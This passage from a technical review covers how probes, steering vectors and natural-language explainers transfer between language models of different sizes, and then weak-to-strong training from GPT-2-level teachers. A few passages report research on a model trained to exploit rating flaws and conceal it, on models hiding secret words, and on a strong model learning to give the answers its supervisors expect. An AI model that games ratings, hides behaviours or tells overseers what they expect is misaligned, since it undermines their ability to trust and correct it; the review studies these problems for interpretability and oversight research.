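A probe is a direction in a model's activation space, and the component of the activations along it indicates whether a concept is present in the text. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Using a small model's probe on a large model requires the downward map, because the large model's activations have to be converted into the small model's activation space before the probe can be applied. Using a small model's steering vector on a large model requires the upward map. If mapping upward is harder, we should expect probes to transfer from small models to large ones more successfully than steering vectors.

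Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight classification datasets and applied them to activations mapped down from Pythia-160M to Pythia-70M. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Probes that used only a few SAE features also beat chance on most datasets, but they did poorly on code and on language identification until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

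For steering, they computed a vector for each of 20 European languages and tested whether it made Gemma answer English prompts in that language. The table gives the share of answers in the right language for five of these languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
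| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

The German vector transfers almost perfectly in both directions. The Greek vector transfers fairly well from the larger model to the 2B model but hardly at all the other way. The 2B model does represent Greek, since its own Greek vector works 85% of the time. Each model also has a direction that produces Czech, but neither map transfers it, so the failure must lie in the maps. Vectors for languages that are common in OpenWebText transferred better, probably because a map is fitted to minimise squared error on mostly English text, and predicting Czech activations accurately would reduce that error very little.

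A model's own vector does not always show the limit of what steering can achieve. In the French row, the 9B model's own vector produced French only 9% of the time, while the vector transferred from the 2B model produced it 69% of the time. Vectors for instructions about format, such as capitalisation, transferred less well than those for languages. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because the maps' training data lacked the special tokens that structure a chat.

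Steering vectors can nevertheless transfer between models that differ much more in size. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* had proposed using affine maps in the same way, to steer large models with vectors from small ones. *VERS* (2026) reports a direction found in Qwen3-1.7B that shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, although the strength of the intervention had to be tuned for each model. Whole activations transferred less well in the same work, so a useful direction can evidently transfer even when the map loses most of the rest of the activation. When *VERS* applied the 1.7B model's tools for explaining activations in words to activations from two larger models, the rebuilt activations kept only 33–39% of the variance, compared with 63% on the 1.7B model itself.

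Some of the loss in steering is unrelated to size. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between three models of similar size from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). They fitted each map separately, without round-trip terms. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed in advance. Within each model, the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that changed behaviour most. A probe that transfers successfully therefore shows that a concept is readable in both models, but not that both use it in the same way.

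### Which features transfer

Chen and colleagues also tested which kinds of features transfer well from the small model to the larger one. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, like one for the last comma in a list, and semantic if it was active in only some versions, like one for food. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction in the small model matched its contribution in the larger model after transfer.

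Structural features transferred consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The pattern was clearest in GPT-2 and similar in the other two pairs. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while their features for basic language structure stay much the same.

That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. All the features came from the small model's dictionary, so the semantic features that failed to transfer are ones the small model represents but the maps could not find in the large model. That makes them candidates for unreliable features, not blind spots. To find blind spots, one would start from the large model's dictionary and test which of its features the small model's activations fail to predict. A simpler explanation for why structural features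 transferred better is that they are active more often and so account for more variance, as Chen and colleagues point out. Minimising squared error therefore favours maps that preserve them.

### Measuring direction without fitting a map

Every result so far depends on the choice of map. The nearest-neighbour comparison of Acevedo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, needs none. Take N inputs, and let rᵢ be the rank that input i's nearest neighbour in one model's activations X has in the other model's activations Y, from 1 for the closest input to N − 1 for the farthest. The information imbalance from X to Y is

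Δ(X → Y) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

If nearest neighbours in X are always nearest neighbours in Y, every rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If X contains no information about Y, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. With 1,000 sentences and an average rank of 100, Δ is about 0.2. Swapping X and Y can change the result, as with the earlier parabola.

The most common measures of similarity can't detect such a difference. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, computes how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. The result is the same whichever model comes first. Acevedo and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which Y was a compressed, noisy copy of X. As the compression increased, CKA and a measure of shared neighbours both fell, but only the information imbalance showed that X was more informative than Y.

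The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b described earlier is a difference in information imbalance, which Acevedo and colleagues computed from the average activations of the last 20 tokens of sentences from novels. The two models were almost interchangeable in the very first layers, and the gap opened in the larger model's favour only after about halfway through the layers.

The dependence on depth may help explain why the stitched pairs disagree. Chen and colleagues stitched GPT-2 small at its midpoint, where the two directions were nearly equal. They stitched both Gemma models about three-quarters of the way through, where the upward direction was far worse. The match with the pattern in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b is suggestive, but the Gemma and GPT-2 pairs differ in many ways besides depth. Stitching a single pair at many depths would be a better test.

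### Asymmetry without missing information

Part of the gap between the two directions could come from pairing layers at different stages of processing, rather than from something the smaller model lacks. Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b at equal relative depth, but they also found that larger models reach their most language-independent stage slightly earlier, and that late layers generally predict earlier layers better than the reverse.

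The measure is also coarse. DeepSeek-V3 processed five captions of a photograph, and DINOv2, an image network, processed the photograph itself. The imbalance was about 0.10 from text to image and 0.30 from image to text. Five captions can't contain more detail than the photograph they describe, so DeepSeek-V3's advantage must concern which photographs belong together rather than the total amount of detail.

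Linear maps have a similar problem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) illustrate it with an extreme case in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. They fed pairs of random numbers into a network with random, untrained parameters, which produced 1,024 activations for each pair. A linear map recovered the two numbers from the activations almost perfectly. In the other direction, a linear map from the two numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations, although the two numbers determine every activation exactly. A wide model can therefore seem to contain more information than a narrow one only because its activations include more nonlinear combinations of the same inputs.

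Some models are also easier to predict than others, whichever model the predictions come from. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary of features for four models of about a billion parameters each, from different families. OLMo-2's features explained 78.0% of the variance in Gemma-3, while Gemma-3's explained 73.6% of the variance in OLMo-2. But the dictionary also explained more of the variance in Gemma-3 from Gemma-3's own features (82.5%) than in OLMo-2 from OLMo-2's own (78.7%). Relative to those scores, OLMo-2's features recovered 94.5% for Gemma-3 and Gemma-3's recovered 93.5% for OLMo-2, so most of OLMo-2's apparent advantage disappears.

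Ognev and colleagues found that their dictionary predicted one model's activations from another's better than the best affine map did, for all twelve ordered pairs of models. This supports the view that affine maps understate what two models share. The comparison somewhat favours the dictionary, because its active features were selected using all four models, including the one being predicted.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

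If small models differ from large ones mainly because they are worse approximations of the same thing, the gaps should close as models improve. Huh and colleagues make a broad version of this claim in their Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that a larger network can come closer to the best representation of its data, if there is one. Another is that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few.

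"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models mainly by the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the ten other inputs with the closest representations in each of two models, then computes the share that appears in both lists. Among 78 image networks, those that performed well on many tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied more. The overlap between language models given captions and image networks given the matching pictures also rose as the language models improved.

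Even so, the overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also concede that a model with less information or capacity may align with a better one only up to a limit. That limit is what matters for a weak model and a strong one, but the hypothesis does not predict where it lies.

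*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the reported trend comes from the measures used. With a fixed number of inputs, CKA gives wide networks a higher score even when their activations are unrelated, because chance similarities do not cancel out in many dimensions. Depth also raises the score when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

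Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each caption goes with the wrong picture, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale so that perfect similarity remains 1. Across 204 pairs of language and image models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

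Other researchers dispute how local this agreement is. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) consider ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs, about 1% of the collection, too coarse to count as fine-grained agreement. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million image–caption pairs, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They also found that the gains in agreement from better language models level off for recent ones. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two image networks, kept their overlap in the larger collection, so this objection is weaker for comparisons between two language models.

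*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differed in more than scale, because the local one compared which inputs are neighbours and the global ones compared numerical similarities. The paper therefore tests a global measure that compares links between inputs but not their lengths. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The share of links that two models have in common also rose with the models' capacity after the shuffling correction. When the lengths of the shared links had to match too, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree. On this evidence, models come to agree more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

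We can't tell directly from any of this how well a decoder would work. An affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances may differ between two models even when one's activations can be perfectly reconstructed from the other's. Matching neighbours don't guarantee that an affine map exists either. Nearest-neighbour overlap, shared links and CKA are also symmetric, so we can't tell from a low score between a weak model and a strong one which model is missing something.

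## One language model explaining another's features in words

Describing in words what a feature responds to may be much easier than reproducing another model's activations number by number, as a fitted map must. People cannot see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to a flower, but they can describe them accurately because cameras make them visible. A language model might likewise describe a feature that its own activations lack, if it has information about when the feature is active and words for the pattern. Researchers have provided this information by marking the activations on samples of text and, more recently, by feeding the activations to the model directly.

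### Explaining a neuron from marked text

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 (the explainer) to explain neurons in GPT-2 (the subject). GPT-4 received passages as a list of tokens, each followed by the activation of one neuron, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 also acted as a simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

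Suppose a neuron activates at 8 on French cities and 0 on everything else, but the explanation is "names of cities". On the words "trains from Lyon to Oslo", the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 8, 0, 8, which gives a correlation of 0.61. The explanation "French cities" would score 1, but only if the simulator identifies Lyon as French. A correct explanation can therefore get a low score because of the simulator's errors.

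OpenAI, in a summary published under the same title, reports that the method covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. More capable explainer models scored higher on average, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. Explanations of larger models scored poorly, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

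Weaker models may score lower as explainers because they are worse at spotting a pattern in a long list of numbers, rather than because they lack concepts. GPT-4 is so much more capable than GPT-2 that missing concepts are an unlikely reason for most of its failures to explain GPT-2's neurons. OpenAI suggests that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, or to a single concept that people have no word for. Scores also improved when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, so some of the failures came from too little evidence.

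Even a high score is weak evidence that an explanation is right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons were active on every text that refers to the proposed concept and on no others, and whether they had the causal role the explanation implies. The explanations GPT-4 was most confident in still had high error rates and little causal support.

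EleutherAI, a research group, applies the method to SAE features instead of neurons. It estimates that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### A model explaining its own features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fed features directly to the explainer. They wanted to know whether a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can, an advantage they call privileged access.

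Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as their main subject model and took its features from SAEs that other researchers had trained. Each feature has a published label. They put the feature's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word's embedding, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to answer with the label. When the explainer's activation space differed in size from the subject's, they also trained a linear map, together with the explainer, to convert the direction first.

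They tested the explainers on 1,550 features left out of training, using a language model to judge how close each answer was to the published label. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which none had seen in training, using a simulator, as Bills and colleagues did. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | SAE features, judge | SAE features, simulator | Whole activations, simulator |
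|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B is far more capable than the subject, but with a random initial map it explained the subject's features much worse than the subject did. Most of this deficit disappeared when Li and colleagues first fitted the map to predict the 70B model's activations from the 8B model's, much as Chen and colleagues fitted their upward maps. The judge's score rose by ten points, and the simulator's score was statistically indistinguishable from the best. The explainer, features and labels were the same in both runs, so the improvement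 must come from how the features were mapped into the explainer. Qwen3-8B started without a pre-trained map, so its six-point deficit is weak evidence that it lacks concepts the subject has.

Whole activations were harder for explainers from outside the subject's immediate family. Even with the pre-trained map, the 70B model did worse than the untrained subject. It seems to have learned to translate single feature directions but not to interpret the mixtures in real activations. Training on fewer features also lowered scores. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score and Qwen3-8B only 35%.

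Li and colleagues also found that explainers generally did better when their activations more closely matched the subject's, entry by entry. The match was about 97% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. With a match near zero, Qwen3-8B has to learn the conversion from scratch, even if it has the same features.

An explainer's general capability can still matter when it has good access to the subject model. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, a close relative with better general skills, scored 57.1 at explaining Gemma-2-9B, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

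### Predicting the effect of a change

In two further tasks, the explainer predicted how the subject's output would change. One used pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Li and colleagues replaced some of the subject's activations on one prompt with those from the other, then trained explainers to predict whether the answer would change and to what. When the subject was Qwen3-8B, the Qwen3-8B explainer was exactly right 64.0% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B explainer 54.1%.

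However, when they trained Qwen3-8B without showing it the replacement activation, it was still right 59.9% of the time. More than half of its lead over Llama-3.1-8B therefore does not come from reading that activation.

The other task did not involve activations. The subject answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicted what it would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's answers correctly 58.1% of the time. A fine-tuned copy of the subject can presumably work out its own answer, while another model has to guess what the subject would say. Both tasks show an advantage from sharing the subject's parameters, but they are poor tests of whether one model can describe another's features.

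### Asking questions about activations

An explainer that can answer arbitrary questions is more useful than one that only writes labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such explainers on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a chatbot's instructions, classifying text, and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. To insert a subject's activation v at a placeholder token, they add it to the explainer's own activation h there, rescaled to the same length:

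h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The explainer had trained only on activations from the original Gemma-2-9B, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that uses a model's internals. So an explainer can report a fact that is absent from its own parameters. But the secrets were ordinary words such as "gold" and "moon", and the explainer already had those concepts.

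In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gave three different answers for three fine-tuned versions of the same model, each with a different secret word. All three versions had processed identical text, so the explainer must have used the activations. This result addresses the common objection that such an explainer merely guesses the text around the activation and answers from that.

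In these experiments, the explainer and the model it explains are almost equally strong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes the usual design, in which both are the same model with two different sets of small add-on parameters.

The same is true of the natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the subject turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Training needs no labels because it rewards accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt activations explain 60–80% of the variance in the originals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such a pair also worked with little loss on lightly fine-tuned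 versions of the original subject.

A text can apparently identify an activation without saying clearly what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes on the activations were still better at classifying them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false details in explanations. For example, an explanation might name a particular king when the passage only mentioned the dynasty. They warn that the explainer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

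The best evidence that the explanations are useful in practice comes from an audit of a model that developers had trained to exploit known flaws in how they rate answers, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the explanations found the cause without access to the training data. But the explainer started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained the relevant knowledge, an advantage that an outside explainer would not have had.

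### Small explainers and larger subjects

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) directly varies the size gap between the subject model and the explainer model. An adapter, a small network trained separately for each subject, converts one activation into a series of vectors that the explainer receives in place of words. In the first stage of training, the explainer stays fixed while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the subject's input text. In the second stage, the adapter and explainer both learn to answer questions about that text. ROUGE-L scores the answers by the word sequences they share with reference answers, and BERTScore scores them by how similar they are in meaning.

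| Explainer | Subject | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | 0.266 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | 0.269 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yi-1.5-34B | 0.299 | 0.377 |

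Larger explainers generally did better on the same subject. But a larger subject did not make the task harder for a 4B explainer, which scored highest on Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features only slightly better than Qwen3-4B explained them, by 0.012 in ROUGE-L (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022), and the interval for BERTScore extended to about zero. With Gemma-3-4B as the subject, there was no clear difference.

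Different training may explain the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues, who found large gaps on whole activations. Their outside explainers had learned only from single feature directions, whereas each explainer here learned from real activations of its subject, using about 470,000 texts and 950,000 questions. That much training seems to remove most of the difficulty of reading another model's activations.

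The result is much weaker evidence about blind spots. The passages were at most 64 tokens long, and a typical question was "What was this person's profession?". An explainer that recovers the gist of the passage can answer using its own concepts, whatever else the larger model represents. The explainer does use the activations, since removing them made answers to factual questions much worse, but it may recover little more from them than the text.

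The answers were also often wrong. Two language models judged 50 answers to factual questions and rated 64–70% of them as at least partly on topic, but only 24–30% as at least partly correct in detail. If every explainer misses most details, differences between their concepts would be hard to see. Results also varied by task, which the overall scores don't show. Models explaining themselves almost always did better than Qwen3-4B on factual questions, but the results for classification and summaries were mixed.

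### Why an explanation fails

An explanation can be poor because the explainer lacks the concept, because the feature has no short description, or because the explainer has no usable access to the activations.

One test for poor access is to improve the access and change nothing else, as Li and colleagues did with the two initial maps for Llama-3.1-70B. Another is to give the explainer marked text, which requires no map. If it describes a feature well from marked text but badly from the activations, it has the words it needs and the problem is access.

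If a feature has no short description, even the subject model should fail to explain it briefly, and longer explanations should help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report something similar for whole activations. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, but cutting the explanation to two or three sentences made the reconstruction substantially worse. They also speculate that a model may be unable to put some information into words at any length, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. A probe that detects a feature no explainer can describe would be evidence of this.

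Low scores need checking before they can be attributed to any of these causes. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that their judge had scored at zero. They attributed about 44% to poor published labels, 11% to the judge, 18% to features active too rarely to characterise, and about 27% to plain mistakes by the explainer.

A missing concept is the hardest cause to establish. Asking the explainer is unreliable, because a model can represent something and still fail to state it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked to infer facts about writers, such as the native language of someone writing in English. It was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. A better test is to run the explainer on the same text and check whether a decoder can predict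 the subject's feature from the explainer's activations. Even if the decoder succeeds, the explainer may be unable to name the feature. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned explainers that fail on particular concepts, and it distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the explainer can verbalise it.

No study described here combines that test with a change in the explainer's strength. Bills and colleagues varied the size of both models, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* varied the explainer's size, but neither sorted the subject's features by whether the explainer has them too.

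A direct comparison could use a family of models trained on the same data, with the largest as the subject. Researchers would test how well a decoder predicts each of the subject's SAE features from each smaller model's activations. They would run the same test on a second copy of the largest model, trained from a different random start, to identify features that are hard to predict just by chance. They would then train every model, including the subject, to describe the features, giving each a well-fitted map and the same labels. Features that the subject itself failed to describe would be marked as hard to describe briefly, and researchers would use marked text to check access.

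If a small model described the features it lacks about as accurately as those it shares with the stronger model, a model would not need to represent a feature to describe it. If instead its mistakes were concentrated among the features it lacks, and larger explainers described those features well, its blind spots would be limiting what it can explain.

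## GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model

A teacher only has to label examples, unlike a decoder or an explainer. Experiments on what a much stronger language model learns from such labels started in December 2023 with Burns and colleagues, who used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. All had the same general design and pretraining data, and none had any training beyond predicting text. The "GPT-2-level" teacher was a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

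### The three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used the three-step experiment described earlier. They split each set of examples in half, trained the teacher on correct labels for one half, and had it label the other.

The first kind of task came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, logical inference and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The teacher's labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes".

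In the second, the models received a chess game's moves as text and had to produce the best next move. The teacher and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.

The third task was reward modelling. The model reads a conversation and two chatbot replies, then predicts which reply a human rater preferred. OpenAI used such predictions to train ChatGPT, so this task is the closest to how developers steer their models.

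### How much of the gap the students closed

Students beat their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size, but the share of the performance gap they recovered (PGR) varied widely. The table shows the results of plain training on the weak labels.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
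| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Share falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No clear improvement |

With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language datasets. With the smallest teacher, the median recovery was about 25%.

Pretraining had included many chess games, so the strong models could already solve some chess puzzles without any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker teachers, some of them did worse than before. PGR does not measure this loss, and a student can outperform its teacher despite it.

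### The confidence loss

The most successful change to plain training lets the student disagree with its teacher. Let f be the student's probability for "yes" and f_w the teacher's. The student's own answer, f̂, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that differs from its target. Training minimises

(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

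This is the same as training on a blended target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the teacher's label f_w is 0.6, α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. If the student's probability is 0.1, its own answer f̂ is 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so its probability barely has to change. Training on the teacher's label alone would have pulled it towards 0.6. If the student's probability is 0.9, f̂ is 1 and the target is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.9, which the student already matches.

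Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is before its own answers count for much. They set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes".

The confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. But the method did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and it sometimes lowered performance when teacher and student were close in size. It also depends on knowing roughly how often each answer is correct, which is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

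### Intermediate models and extra text

In chess, plain training worked well when the gap between teacher and student was small and badly when it was large, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which splits a large gap into smaller steps. The teacher labelled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a second, larger model, which then did the same for the student. This improved results most for the largest students. It brought only small gains on the language datasets and none in reward modelling. This makes sense, because recovery on those tasks did not fall as the gap grew.

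For reward modelling, the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including the badly rated replies, without seeing which ones people preferred. The aim was to make the task more familiar before the student saw any labels. This generative fine-tuning raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. It may have helped the student indirectly, since some replies could have come from people or stronger models.

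Most of the other methods tried brought no improvement, including stronger regularisation, losses designed for noisy labels, and training for consistent answers to rephrased questions. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of its labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues expected that a student given unlimited weak labels would copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. This prediction assumes that the student can represent the teacher's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarises later theory in which the student inherits only the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent. But the prediction has some empirical support. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which adding teacher-labelled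 examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity than the teacher.

The same drift appeared within single training runs. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. It was learning the teacher's errors rather than memorising particular examples. Finding the point where accuracy peaked requires correct labels, but stopping there would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and about 5 in reward modelling, compared with the end of training.

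Agreement between student and teacher is another way to measure copying. If a teacher answers 70% of questions correctly, a perfect student agrees with it on exactly those 70%. A student that agrees on 85% must share at least half of the teacher's mistakes, because at least 15 of those 85 percentage points must come from the 30% of questions the teacher got wrong. Burns and colleagues found that agreement under plain training was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students copied some errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong.

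Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. It would be very good news if this trend continued, but it may depend on the kind of mistakes that small language models make. To test this, Burns and colleagues produced several sets of artificial labels with the same number of errors in different places. One set had errors at random, another had them on the longest questions, and others had them where the ceiling model was least confident or where it was correct with the most confidence.

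Equally accurate labels produced very different results depending on where the errors fell. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they quickly learned the error pattern when the errors were on the longest questions. A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its student's performance.

### Getting a model to use what it knows

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to eliciting knowledge the strong model already has. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should have some idea of whether code does what the user asked. On this view, weak-to-strong generalisation works best when the task is salient, meaning the strong model already represents it prominently.

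Two of the experiments fit this well. One used seven of the language datasets and, instead of fine-tuning the models, gave them a prompt with five correctly answered examples. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, and five examples are surely too few to teach a new skill.

In the other experiment, they trained linear probes on the activations of the model's last layer. A probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, which was also better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had evidently made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations.

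The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody has a good independent measure of salience, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. They could not explain why results were so much worse on reward modelling than on the language datasets. If we call a task salient whenever the student does well, no result could count against the hypothesis. The improvement from generative fine-tuning is better evidence, because it came from an intervention meant to raise salience. Theoretical work often assumes that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, assumes that pretraining has given the model the directions in activation space that matter for the task.

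Correct labels can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than they had without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A teacher who is reliable only on easy cases, and labels only those, might therefore fail to bring out a skill in hard ones. On the language datasets, however, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

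### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than having people supervise a model more capable than themselves.

They call the first one "imitation saliency". GPT-4 had no particular reason to learn how a small language model answers questions, so the small model's mistakes were hard for it to imitate. But a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. It might then learn to give the answer its supervisors expect.

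Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of imitation by adding a sentence to every question that stated the teacher's answer as an opinion, which made the teacher trivially easy to copy. With plain training, average recovery fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, the method that worked best in the main experiments, recovery fell from around 80% to about 5%, although a few datasets still showed a real gain.

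The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contained science questions like those in the test, with good answers written by people. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. A model would have to develop those abilities in some other way, and they may be harder to draw out.

In an image version of the test, AlexNet, the network whose blind spots for birds Liang and colleagues had studied, labelled ImageNet photographs for two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels. Only a linear classifier on top of each DINO network was trained on AlexNet's labels.

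| Student | AlexNet (teacher) | Student | Strong ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
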